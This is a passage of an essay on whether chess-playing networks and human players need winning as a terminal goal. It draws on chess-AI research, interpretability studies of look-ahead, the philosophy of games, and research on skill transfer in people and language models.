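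The network had trouble finishing games because of its training labels. When Stockfish sees a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score, and the researchers recorded every such case as a 100 per cent chance of winning. So the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The network also has no memory of its previous moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another and eventually draw or even lose. To address this, the researchers checked whether the five best moves all had predicted values above 99 per cent and, if Stockfish confirmed this, played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

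This is a small point in Kruel's favour. The network could judge very well who was winning, but its labels did not distinguish being about to win from getting closer to the end of the game. Because that part of the goal was left out, it failed to win some games it should have won. The rest of its ability survived, and it could still reach the winning positions in which the problem appeared.

### One position and three ways to choose

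Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to imitate Stockfish's moves directly, without predicting how good each one was. To see what difference this makes, suppose White's king is in check and White has only three legal moves. The queen can take the checking piece, a pawn can take it, or the king can step aside. The king move looks timid but is best. Three networks might give these moves the following numbers, all of which are invented:

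| Move | Predicted chance of winning | Probability that Stockfish plays it | Probability that a human plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| King steps aside | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| Queen takes | 58% | 5% | 65% |
| Pawn takes | 26% | 20% | 10% |

The value predictor gets its 80 per cent by averaging over the bands, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there are only three bands, centred on 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the predictor gives them probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 per cent for the king move. The average is 0.5 + 7.5 + 72, which is 80 per cent. The predictor does the same for the other moves, compares the averages and moves the king.

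The Stockfish imitator also moves the king, because it predicts that Stockfish would. The predictor of human moves captures with the queen, because most people would. Only the value predictor uses an estimate of the chance of winning.

The difference becomes clear if someone wants the program to lose. If it is set to choose the move with the lowest number, the value predictor will make the pawn capture, which is the worst move, but the imitator will capture with the queen, which is the second-best. The imitator learned from its training which move Stockfish ranks first, but very little about the order of the others. Ruoss and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that a network orders the moves exactly as Stockfish does and 0 means no relation. In a comparison of small networks, the value predictor scored 0.259 and the imitator 0.116.

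The imitator was also the weaker player. When small versions of both were trained on the same 40 million examples, the value predictor was 252 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81 per cent against the imitator. This may be partly because the imitator's training data showed only the best moves and gave no information about bad ones.

The disadvantage varies between networks. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of about 240 million parameters on 500 million games that an earlier network from the Leela family had played against itself. When it played its most probable move, it had a rating of 2347, against 2299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues. When it compared the estimated results of all legal moves instead, it gained only 38 points. The same change raised AlphaZero's rating by 215 points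 and Leela's by 126 in the earlier tournament. The conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a network that predicts good moves well enough seems to lose little by not estimating its chances before each move.

### Networks that learned from people

Maia, which Ruoss and colleagues describe briefly, learned from 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. It was trained to predict accurately rather than to play well, so if most players at some level would blunder in a position, the blunder is the correct prediction. Maia plays reasonable chess only because people usually play reasonable moves.

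Such a network can learn much that nobody labelled for it. Karvonen found that a network trained on lists of chess moves can learn to track the state of the board, although it is never given the board as input (cited in Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a network that copies people can play better than they do, a result they called transcendence. In Mészáros and colleagues' summary of the experiment, a transformer trained to predict moves in a large collection of games played better than any individual player in the collection. One explanation is that the errors of different players cancel out. Suppose each player finds the right move in some position 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of four different mistakes. The right move is then the most probable one, so a network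 that always plays the most probable move gets this position right every time.

This works only when the mistakes differ. In the position with the three legal moves, 65 per cent of people make the same mistaken queen capture, and a network that copies them makes it every time. A program that searched far enough ahead could calculate that the capture was worse.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general language model trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. It may have had goals, but nobody built it to play chess. It received the record of the game so far as text and supplied the next move. Over 181 games, mostly against bots, it reached a rating of 1755. It solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 56.1 per cent for the version of AlphaZero that plays the most probable move.

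### Whether these networks borrow their goal

Kruel could answer that these networks do depend on a goal, but that it comes from the source of their training data. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays well because it was trained on data labelled by Stockfish, which gives checkmate a score of 32,000. Human games contain good moves because the people who played them were mostly trying to win.

This correctly explains where the ability comes from, but the ability has often been passed on more times than it seems. Ruoss and colleagues mention that Stockfish's evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb. If everyone who produced the data had moved pieces at random, a network that copied their moves would have learned to play at random.

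But like Kruel's earlier appeal to culture and education, the objection shows only that the goal was part of the system's history, not that the finished network needs it. A sailor can rely on a printed tide table, which calculates nothing itself, because somebody calculated the tides beforehand.

The data don't even have to come from a competent player. AlphaZero had no expert to copy, and its first games were random. Its designers supplied the criterion of success, as Kruel would expect, through rules that determined who had won and a training process that used the result. The program could then use search to produce better games to learn from.

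One drawback of borrowing is that it limits strength. In the tournament, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time limits as when it labelled the data, was rated 2711. The researchers think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data. Transcendence offers a way past this limit when the data come from many players with different weaknesses, but it helps much less when they all come from one engine.

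A borrowed goal may also be hard to change. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of about 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess, and then had it play Horde, a chess variant. Almost 96 per cent of its moves were legal, although its training had included no boards like this. As Black, it had to capture all of White's pawns instead of checkmating a king, and it won 76 of 250 games against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish. It won only 31 of 250 as White, which starts with only pawns but still has to deliver checkmate. It probably did better with the unfamiliar goal because capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too.

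The network still finished last in that tournament, behind even the weakest Fairy-Stockfish. In ordinary chess it had finished third of six, against Stockfish at its five lowest levels. Once a programmer had written the new goal into the engine, the engine could search for ways to reach it, while the network had only habits that it had learned for another game. So an explicit goal is a real advantage when the definition of winning changes. The advantage is smaller when the goal stays the same and only the position is strange: in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, the network's rating on Lichess was 1571, compared with 1550 in ordinary chess. (It did worse in Chess960 against Stockfish, finishing fifth of six.)

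### Looking ahead without being told to

Nobody programmed the imitators to search, and they seem to go straight from a position to a move, but training might have led them to work through future moves internally. If so, they might also contain something like a goal that isn't visible in their design.

Jenner and colleagues looked for such a process in a version of Leela's network that had learned to reproduce the output of an earlier network's search. They ran the network without the engine's search program, and it still had a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

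In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the mate, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though no piece moves there until two half-moves later.

To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the choice of move changed a lot, that square must have carried information the choice depended on.

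The square where the third half-move would land was unusually important. Interfering with it in the network's tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Interfering with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

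Two further results support the same explanation. One component of the network often passed information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Setting just one of about 1.5 million numbers of this kind to zero could lower the probability the network gave the correct move from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The researchers also trained a simple probe, a small model that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict the landing square of the third half-move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they applied the method to a network with random settings, which rules out the possibility that the probe was solving the puzzles on its own.

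This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. It doesn't show how often the network does so, because the researchers chose hard puzzles that it had solved. They also didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search program does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though its behaviour varied greatly between positions.

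Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same methods to "forgotten" puzzles to test whether the network's look-ahead fails there or something else overrules it. It concludes that the look-ahead is overridden by learned priors, roughly what the network has learned about which moves tend to be good. A person can make the same kind of mistake by calculating a sacrifice correctly and then rejecting it because it looks wrong. This would be a strange failure for Stockfish, because a forced mate found by its search outranks any ordinary consideration.

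None of these experiments found a goal inside the network. A network could represent the next few good moves without representing that they win. Some evidence suggests that Leela's network represents both, because blocking information about what a piece could do after the third half-move often damaged its choice of move. A separate output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and it shares most of the network with the output that picks the move. But to show that the network uses winning as a goal, somebody would have to find an internal quantity that represents winning, reverse it, and see the network start choosing losing moves.

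Even if somebody found that the network contains an estimate of who is winning, it would be odd to call winning the network's terminal goal on that evidence. Training rewarded the network for matching the choices of a search, and such an estimate would help it do that, just as an idea of what a speaker is trying to say helps a listener guess the next word.

For chess, the evidence supports part of Kruel's argument. All the strong programs described here depend on information shaped by the pursuit of winning, whether from human players, Stockfish or AlphaZero's training on its own results. Explicit search for a win makes a program stronger, and an explicit goal makes it easier to redirect. But a network can play strong chess by choosing the move it predicts a good player would make, without being given a goal to consult during the game. Nothing found inside such networks so far suggests that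 they need winning as a terminal goal.

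## How people play to win without winning as a final end

Bensinger replied that people can play chess well without wanting to win for its own sake. Philosophers of games have explained how this is possible, and their examples also show where a player's ultimate reasons for playing affect what she does.

### The goal, the rules and the reason for accepting them

The best-known analysis of game-playing is *The Grasshopper* (1978), by the philosopher Bernard Suits. Suits had already set out its main parts in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). He imagines asking a long-distance runner why he entered a race. The runner could truthfully answer that he wants to take part, to win, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. These are different goals, because a runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning.

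In a race, Suits calls crossing the line first the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for "game"), because one can describe it without mentioning the game. Winning is the lusory goal, and it requires the runner to cross the line first by permitted means. Suits groups taking part with wealth, glory and security, as something people want out of life rather than a goal within the game.

The rules that make up a game forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the pre-lusory goal. Shooting a boxer is the surest way to keep him down for a count of ten, but it doesn't win the match. Outside games, people usually give up an efficient method because it has bad effects, as cutting off one's head would if it were used to cure a toothache. A runner stays off the infield only because a rule forbids crossing it, and he accepts the rule because without it there would be no race to run. Suits calls this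 acceptance the lusory attitude. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* quotes Suits's short definition from *The Grasshopper*, that playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In chess, the pre-lusory goal is a position in which the enemy king is under attack and can't escape. Chess fits the analysis a little less neatly than running does, because explaining "can't escape" requires the rules for how pieces move. The woman at the club could produce such a position by rearranging the pieces while her opponent is away, but she doesn't, because she wants the position only as the result of a game.

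An engine like Stockfish never has this choice, because its program generates legal moves and searches among them. It has the same goal at the board as she does, but nothing that corresponds to her reason for following the rules.

### Playing for the win and playing for the struggle

Suits's analysis leaves open whether players ultimately care about winning. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of player. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as prize money. A striving player takes up an interest in winning in order to experience the struggle. One person can be both, such as someone who plays poker for the money and also enjoys the struggle.

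As part of his evidence that striving play exists, Nguyen describes playing racquetball with his wife, which he took up for health and enjoyment. He supposes that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he should accept. But he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games. During a game, though, he still has to try as hard as he can to win, or neither of them will enjoy it.

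He also describes what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and are most fun when they fail. In one, everyone stumbles around with a paper bag on their head and tries to pull off the other players' bags. The last person still wearing one has won, and the best part is watching how long it takes them to realise. The players try to win, but nobody would play this game for the sake of winning.

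Even people who play for the enjoyable struggle rarely treat winning as only a means to it. Nguyen illustrates the exception with a story about a friend's ten-year-old son, who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could keep beating him. If the woman at the club thought like this, she would have a reason to overlook a checkmate in an untimed game, because checkmate would end her fun. Players rarely do this, Nguyen argues, because a striving player has to put her larger purpose aside, so that winning occupies her mind "as if it were a final end".

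He calls a goal of this kind a disposable end. In one of his examples, friends play a new board game in which whoever collects the most green tokens wins. For an hour they try hard to collect green tokens, and then they put them away in a bag and forget them. Achievement players and striving players both lose interest in the tokens when the game ends, but only achievement players still care about winning games.

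Camp replies that disposable ends are not especially unusual, since people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. If Camp is right, the woman at the club is an ordinary case, which supports Bensinger's argument.

### Whether an adopted goal is a real one

While the striving player is playing, no other goal steers her away from winning moves, which is a reply to the sceptic who says she only pretends to want to win. Nguyen compares her with a con man who pretends to love a millionaire to get their money. If he can make the millionaire more dependent on him by wrecking their confidence, he will, although nobody who loved them would.

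A chess player who says that she wants to win really has that goal, because she looks for winning moves. Nguyen borrows a contrasting example of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which children pretend that tree stumps are bears. The children say they are escaping from the bears, but they run towards more stumps because they actually want the excitement of the chase.

A harder objection comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that nobody can acquire a genuine desire just because having it would be useful. Suppose a car salesman takes a pill to make himself want moonroofs, because enthusiasm sells cars. He then loses his job, and his employer offers him a discount on a car with a moonroof. Millgram thinks he won't pay extra for the moonroof, since he will remember that he never had any reason to think moonroofs worth having. The pill therefore did not give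 him a real desire. By the same reasoning, a desire to win acquired for the sake of the struggle would not be real either.

Nguyen points out that the salesman benefits from having the desire even if he never acts on it, whereas a chess player gets her struggle only if she acts on her desire to win. Her reason for acquiring the desire is therefore also a reason to try to win. This seems right, and it suggests that a goal can be real even if it is temporary. Winning is her goal for those two hours because it guides her moves and determines which of them were mistakes.

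In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, a review of Nguyen's later book *Games: Agency as Art*, Hurka (2021) thinks Nguyen's picture of striving play is too simple. Many players want to face pressure, but most of them can't feel much if they care about winning only until the game ends, so they need something extra at stake. Hurka quotes the golfer Lee Trevino's remark that pressure is playing for five dollars with two in your pocket. So the people who most enjoy the struggle often care about winning outside the game as well.

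This is a fair criticism of how often Nguyen's pure case occurs. It supports Kruel less, because Trevino's golfer wants to win to avoid owing money he doesn't have, which makes winning an instrumental goal. Both the golfer and the striving player therefore fit Bensinger's claim.

### The child who plays for sweets

In *After Virtue*, the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a player whose reasons change. *The Nature of the Virtues* (MacIntyre, 1981) reprints the passage. An adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. The adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible for the child.

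The child now plays to win, but as long as sweets are its only reason for playing, it has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to value things that only chess or a similar game can provide, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and competitive intensity. He calls these goods internal to the game, whereas sweets, money and prestige are external, because there are always other ways to get them. If a child who cares about the internal goods cheats, it defeats itself rather than the adult.

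Suppose two children, one at each stage, have played the same thirty moves against the same adult, who then leaves the room. The first child cheats by moving a rook to a better square, while the second keeps thinking about the position. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the thirty moves, because the same adopted goal explained both games until then. This illustrates a practical implication of the theorem by MacDermott and colleagues, that a player's moves alone may not show whether she plays for the win or for the prize.

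The children would also differ if the adult offered them the sweets without a game. The first would take them and leave. If the adult offered a much weaker opponent, the first child would be delighted and the second would probably be bored. But if the adult never leaves the room or changes the offer, he may not find out which child he is teaching. He would be in the same position as the researchers who trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level.

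Good behaviour when nobody is watching is an imperfect test too, because the first child may just be afraid that the adult will come back. MacIntyre also allows that a great chess player can be mean-spirited, so someone may love the game but occasionally cheat for prestige, and miss some of what the game could have given them.

An agent's final goals can therefore strongly affect how it behaves around a task, even if they hardly affect how well it performs the task. Someone who hires a chess player for an exhibition match may need to know only that she will try to win, but would need to know what else she wants before leaving her alone with the prize money.

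### What picks up a goal and puts it down again

Distinguishing terminal goals from adopted ones resolves much of the 2013 dispute. Bensinger was right that the woman at the club doesn't have checkmate as a terminal goal, and Kruel was right that she needs a criterion of success, which her adopted goal gives her.

Kruel could still ask what makes her adopt the goal. In Nguyen's account, a player has a temporary set of aims within a larger set. Someone playing *Super Mario Kart* acts to win the race, but his wider interests remain in the background and determine whether he keeps playing. He will stop if a fire alarm goes off or a friend in distress messages him.

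Often something much smaller is enough to make a player drop the goal of winning. Suppose a host gets some awkward guests to play charades, and they start to bicker. He stops the game. Winning at charades now seems pointless to him, so he doesn't regretfully weigh it against keeping the peace. He took up the goal because he wanted a pleasant party, and he drops it for the same reason.

A chess engine has no such second layer, and a person decides when to start it and switch it off. A general system that worked without constant supervision would presumably need some way to make such decisions itself. So it matters whether the thing that selects adopted goals has to be a terminal goal.

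### The argument that there must be a final goal

Aristotle gave a version of the usual argument for saying yes near the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The woman wants to win because she wants a good game, and she wants a good game because she enjoys the company. If she wants company for the sake of something else, we can ask why she wants that too. If every goal depended on another, the chain would go on forever or go in a circle, and she would have no reason to begin. So it must stop at something she wants for its own sake.

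Suits has a short dialogue in which two such chains end. Smith and Jones are travelling from A to C, and a rule forbids going through B, the fastest route. Smith wants the rule abolished. Jones wants to keep it, because he aims to reach C without going through B before a man called Robinson does. Smith finds this ridiculous. Jones asks why *he* is going to C, and Smith says there is a concert there and he likes concerts. Jones agrees that this is one of the best reasons there is, and says he likes trying to beat Robinson by the long way round.

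The argument is strong if it is only about reasons, because someone who could never say that they liked or valued anything for itself would have trouble explaining why they did anything. But it proves less than Kruel needs. Even if every chain of reasons stops somewhere, they need not all stop in the same place. Smith may like concerts, his daughter and a quiet breakfast, with no single goal that explains all three.

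The final reason can also be vague. Smith's liking for concerts is enough to get him to C, although he couldn't define a successful evening as precisely as the rules of chess define checkmate. Even if every capable agent needs to value something for its own sake, it doesn't follow that what it values must be precise.

The argument also assumes that people adopt goals for reasons, but a man who has gone to the chess club every Thursday for thirty years may go this Thursday out of habit. Keeping up the routine need not be a terminal goal for him. If the club moved to Wednesdays and he went then without minding, the routine would have been a cause of his playing and not something he wanted. Such habits may have begun with a goal, as the skills of a network trained on Stockfish's judgements began with Stockfish's score for mate, but the goal doesn't have to be there now.

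### Several desires, and desires that change

People who want several things for their own sake still have to choose between them. According to Nguyen, Millgram thinks that various desires belong to one person because they can all be weighed against one another, so that thinking about buying a car brings the budget to mind. Millgram also thinks that final ends change slowly, as people try new jobs, hobbies or political allegiances and find out whether they fit. Nguyen objects that players deliberately stop weighing most of their interests for an hour and take up new ends within minutes. Both can explain what a person does next without assuming a single permanent goal.

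Someone who favours a single goal could reply with a point from economics. If the woman's choices between company, money and sleep are consistent enough, she behaves as though she were maximising a single utility function. This is true, but the function may only summarise her choices. She need not consult it, and the economist would have to write a new one when her tastes changed. A utility function like this is also very different from the single, clearly defined goal that Kruel had in mind when he asked about checkmate.

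MacIntyre's child is an example of such a change. At first it wants sweets, and it may end up wanting to play well. The adult arranged the circumstances, but the child came to care about chess by playing, not because caring served a higher goal. MacIntyre thinks that whole activities change in this way too, and that neither painting nor physics has a goal fixed for all time. He says that nobody asked whether a saint's face in a medieval painting resembled the real person. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters cared a great deal about resemblance.

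### Curiosity and goals that a learner sets itself

Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when someone does a thing for the interest or enjoyment of doing it. Researchers have tried to give machines something similar. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner reported putting a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and strike. They gave it no task. It tried to predict the results of its actions, and it preferred the kinds of action for which its predictions were improving fastest.

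At first the robot moved more or less at random. Then it went through periods of mostly looking around, biting or striking, regardless of where the toys were. Later it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one it could hit. It lost interest in an activity once it could predict the results well. Because the robot sought to improve its predictions rather than to be surprised, it had no reason to keep watching something like television static, which it could never learn to predict.

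Later systems from Oudeyer's research group choose among goals as well as actions. A simulated robot arm may practise pushing a block or stacking it, and it spends more time on the goals where its success rate is changing fastest. Each goal lasts for one attempt, so the arm adopts it much as a chess player adopts the goal of winning this evening's game.

A defender of the regress argument would say that these machines have a terminal goal, which is to learn as fast as possible. This is reasonable, since the designers wrote the measure of learning into the program and it never changes. But the measure doesn't specify a final state of the world the way the rules of chess specify checkmate. A fixed rule for choosing goals can replace a fixed outcome to aim at. We can't tell from the experiment how far this would take a more capable machine, because a play mat with two toys offers very little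 to learn.

### Declining to play

The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that a general intelligence must be able to choose its own goals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) starts from the claim that every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program more narrowly to the lines of play most likely to lead to its fixed goal. AlphaZero fits this description, since it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

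According to Deutsch, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to win at chess too, but it could refuse to play, decide halfway through that it prefers the most interesting continuation to a win, or invent a new game. An engine can't have any of these ideas because its designers have excluded them, and Deutsch writes that this "disability is the very means by which it plays chess". An AGI's goals would be ideas like any others, which it would create and improve as it went along. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes a later version of this view, in which human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

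Deutsch concludes nearly the opposite of what Kruel does. He expects a fixed goal to make a thinker less capable. His evidence is that human technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He believes prehistoric societies trained everyone to seek rewards and avoid punishments, and that this destroyed people's ability to solve unexpected problems. But we know very little about how prehistoric people brought up their children, and Deutsch infers much of his account from the lack of progress it is supposed to explain.

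His examples of declining to play are also weak evidence, because they show only that winning the game is not the agent's terminal goal. An AGI that gives up a win for an interesting position seems to value interesting positions more than winning. If it refuses to play at all, something must have made refusing seem better. The woman at the club would go home if none of her friends had come, and her leaving would be good evidence that she wanted company all along. An agent with a different goal, which it could never change, would also decline to play chess whenever chess didn't serve that goal.

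Deutsch would answer that an AGI could also criticise and replace its liking for interesting positions. It would need some basis for doing so, but this could be whatever else it believed and wanted at the time, and those beliefs and wants could change later too. In a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted that a mind need not be an algorithm for solving one particular problem. He said it might just run "the way human thought happens to run", and that he was interested in the mechanism.

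Deutsch is probably right that an agent can work like this, since people seem to revise their aims in much the same way, but he has not shown that a general system must. A machine with a fixed terminal goal could still take up chess, bridge or physics when that was useful and drop them afterwards, and it might be just as hard to beat while it was playing.

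## Does skill in one domain carry over to others?

Bensinger asked why a superintelligence should generalise less easily than humans, who learned chess although they did not evolve to play it. The answer depends on the meaning of "generalise", which people use in at least three ways.

Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance at another. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar, such as chess and a chess variant, and far when they are dissimilar, such as chess and algebra.

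Suppose a student learned chess and algebra in the same way, by practising and correcting her mistakes, but neither skill helped her with the other. Her method of learning is still general. A learning algorithm is general in this sense if engineers can use it to train one machine for chess and another for Go.

People may also use "general" to mean only that a single person or machine can do many things. A woman may be able to play chess and do algebra, whether or not learning one helped her learn the other. A chess computer and a calculator that does algebra have both skills between them, but each machine has only one.

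In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two students reach the same strength at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000, the first is the more efficient learner. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess, so its strength alone is poor evidence of intelligence under this definition. But someone who wants to know what a machine can do, or how dangerous it is, may care about its skill and not how many games it needed.

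### What chess does for people who learn it

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on another board. A master put about sixteen pieces in the right places, a good amateur about eight, and a beginner about four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random and repeated the test. The master now did no better than the beginner, and both placed only a few pieces correctly.

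So the master did not have an unusually good memory in general. He recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a unit, much as a reader remembers a word without memorising its letters. Chase and Simon tested only three people, but later studies with more players found nearly the same result, except that masters keep a small advantage on random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

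Many schools teach chess hoping it will help pupils in other subjects. In a 2016 meta-analysis, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons, with over 5,000 pupils. On average, pupils who had learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading.

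Hardly any of these studies had an active control group, in which the comparison pupils also get a new activity. Children may try harder for a while because a visitor has brought something exciting into the classroom, and without such a group, a study can't distinguish this from an effect of chess. Sala and Gobet therefore ran two experiments in which some children learned chess, some learned another board game, and the rest had their usual lessons. The larger experiment had 233 children and used checkers as the other game. After 25 hours of chess, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. The smaller experiment, which used Go, found no significant difference either.

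The best evidence comes from a trial in England by John Jerrim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to have 30 hours of chess lessons during the school day or to carry on as usual. About 4,000 children took part, mostly aged nine or ten. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups' results in national mathematics tests were practically the same, and chess had not improved reading or science either. An effect as big as the one in the meta-analysis should have been visible in a trial this large.

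Thirty hours of lessons only produce beginners, so the trial can't show what ten years of serious chess would do. Strong players do tend to score a little higher on reasoning tests. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But people who reason well may learn chess faster and stay with it longer, and the experiments give little reason to think that chess improved their reasoning.

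Chess skill transfers very little in people, but the capacity to learn chess is general. Nobody selected the children in Jerrim's trial for talent, and they were learning fractions and spelling in the same year. Bensinger's comparison depends only on this general capacity. It does not imply that a machine that becomes very good at one thing will become good at others as a result.

### One method and one machine

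AlphaZero is a general method in the second sense. Its designers used the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but they trained a separate network from scratch for each. The result was three networks that each mastered one game, though people sometimes cite AlphaZero as a single machine that mastered all three. The network that beat Stockfish couldn't play Go, because its inputs and outputs described a chessboard.

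*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, a single trained network that can handle many tasks. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world for which a program can generate an enormous number of tasks. In one kind of task, the agent has to discover by trial and error that two objects turn into a third when they touch, and then use the new object to reach its goal. It gets several attempts, and its weights don't change between them, so whatever it learned on the first attempt must be in its working memory.

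Over a handful of attempts, AdA improved at tasks it had not seen in training about as quickly as human players did. AdA is closer to the human case than AlphaZero is, because the trained system itself can learn something new. Its developers trained it on a huge variety of tasks, which favoured the ability to learn quickly over any particular solution. But all the tasks took place in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and movements, so they were much more alike than chess and algebra are. And if AdA's long training counts as experience, as it should on Chollet's definition, AdA looks less efficient than a human.

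### Training a language model on games

Schools have tried to improve children's mathematics with chess, and researchers have tried something similar with language models. *SPIRAL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on simple games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one of three cards and can make a single bet. The model received a reward for winning, and its opponent improved as it did because the opponent was a copy of it.

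After training on Kuhn poker alone, the model scored 8.6 per cent higher on mathematics tests and 8.4 per cent higher on tests of general reasoning. It improved more than a model trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. Adding noughts and crosses and a simple negotiation game to the training raised its scores further. A stronger model that had already learned to reason at length gained only 2 per cent.

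Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits of thought that are useful in both domains. A player who holds the middle card has to consider what happens if the opponent has the high card or the low one, and weigh each case by its probability. Someone who splits a proof into cases does something similar. If this is right, it is far transfer of a kind that chess lessons have not produced in children.

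But training on Kuhn poker could have just brought out abilities that the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model from the same Qwen family on mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a set of problems rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained much less from rewards like these. Random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so it must already have had the abilities that the training brought out. To rule this out for Kuhn poker, researchers would need the equivalent of an active control group, such as a model that plays the same games for rewards unrelated to who wins.

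Training a general model on chess itself has had mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hwang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on chess puzzles stopped helping once the models solved 25 to 30 per cent of them. Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models could not keep track of the board well enough to benefit from more practice.

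### General language models at the chessboard

The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best available test of Bensinger's question, because they are competent at many tasks and nobody built them mainly to play chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 of them, first against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn it could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move, but it had no record of the game so far. A model that kept giving invalid answers lost the game.

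Most of the models did badly even against this opponent. Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50 per cent. The reasoning models won 45 per cent of their games on average, and the others won fewer than 1 per cent. The weaker group was rarely checkmated, but lost 72 per cent of its games by failing to give a valid answer. For these models, the test measured how well they followed a procedure and is weak evidence of how well they could have played.

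The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength levels that its makers have matched to chess.com ratings. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, reached a rating of 758, which Kolasani and colleagues describe as slightly above the site's average player and far below a master.

Small changes in the procedure had large effects. Against the random player, o4-mini at low effort scored 73 per cent in the standard version and 97 per cent when it received the board and the legal moves automatically and only had to choose a move. Without the option of asking for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 62 to 37 per cent, while o4-mini rose to 87. A human player's strength would not change this much if someone described the same position differently.

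These results are surprising next to that of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reached 1755 in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues described earlier. The ratings are on different scales, but o3 is much more capable at almost everything else. The older model had an easier format because it continued a record of the game, which is how chess games appear in the text that language models learn from. Its training data may also have helped. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the chess games in GPT-4's training data were only those between players rated at least 1800. So a general model may owe some of its chess skill to someone deliberately choosing good games for its training data, even though winning was never its training objective.

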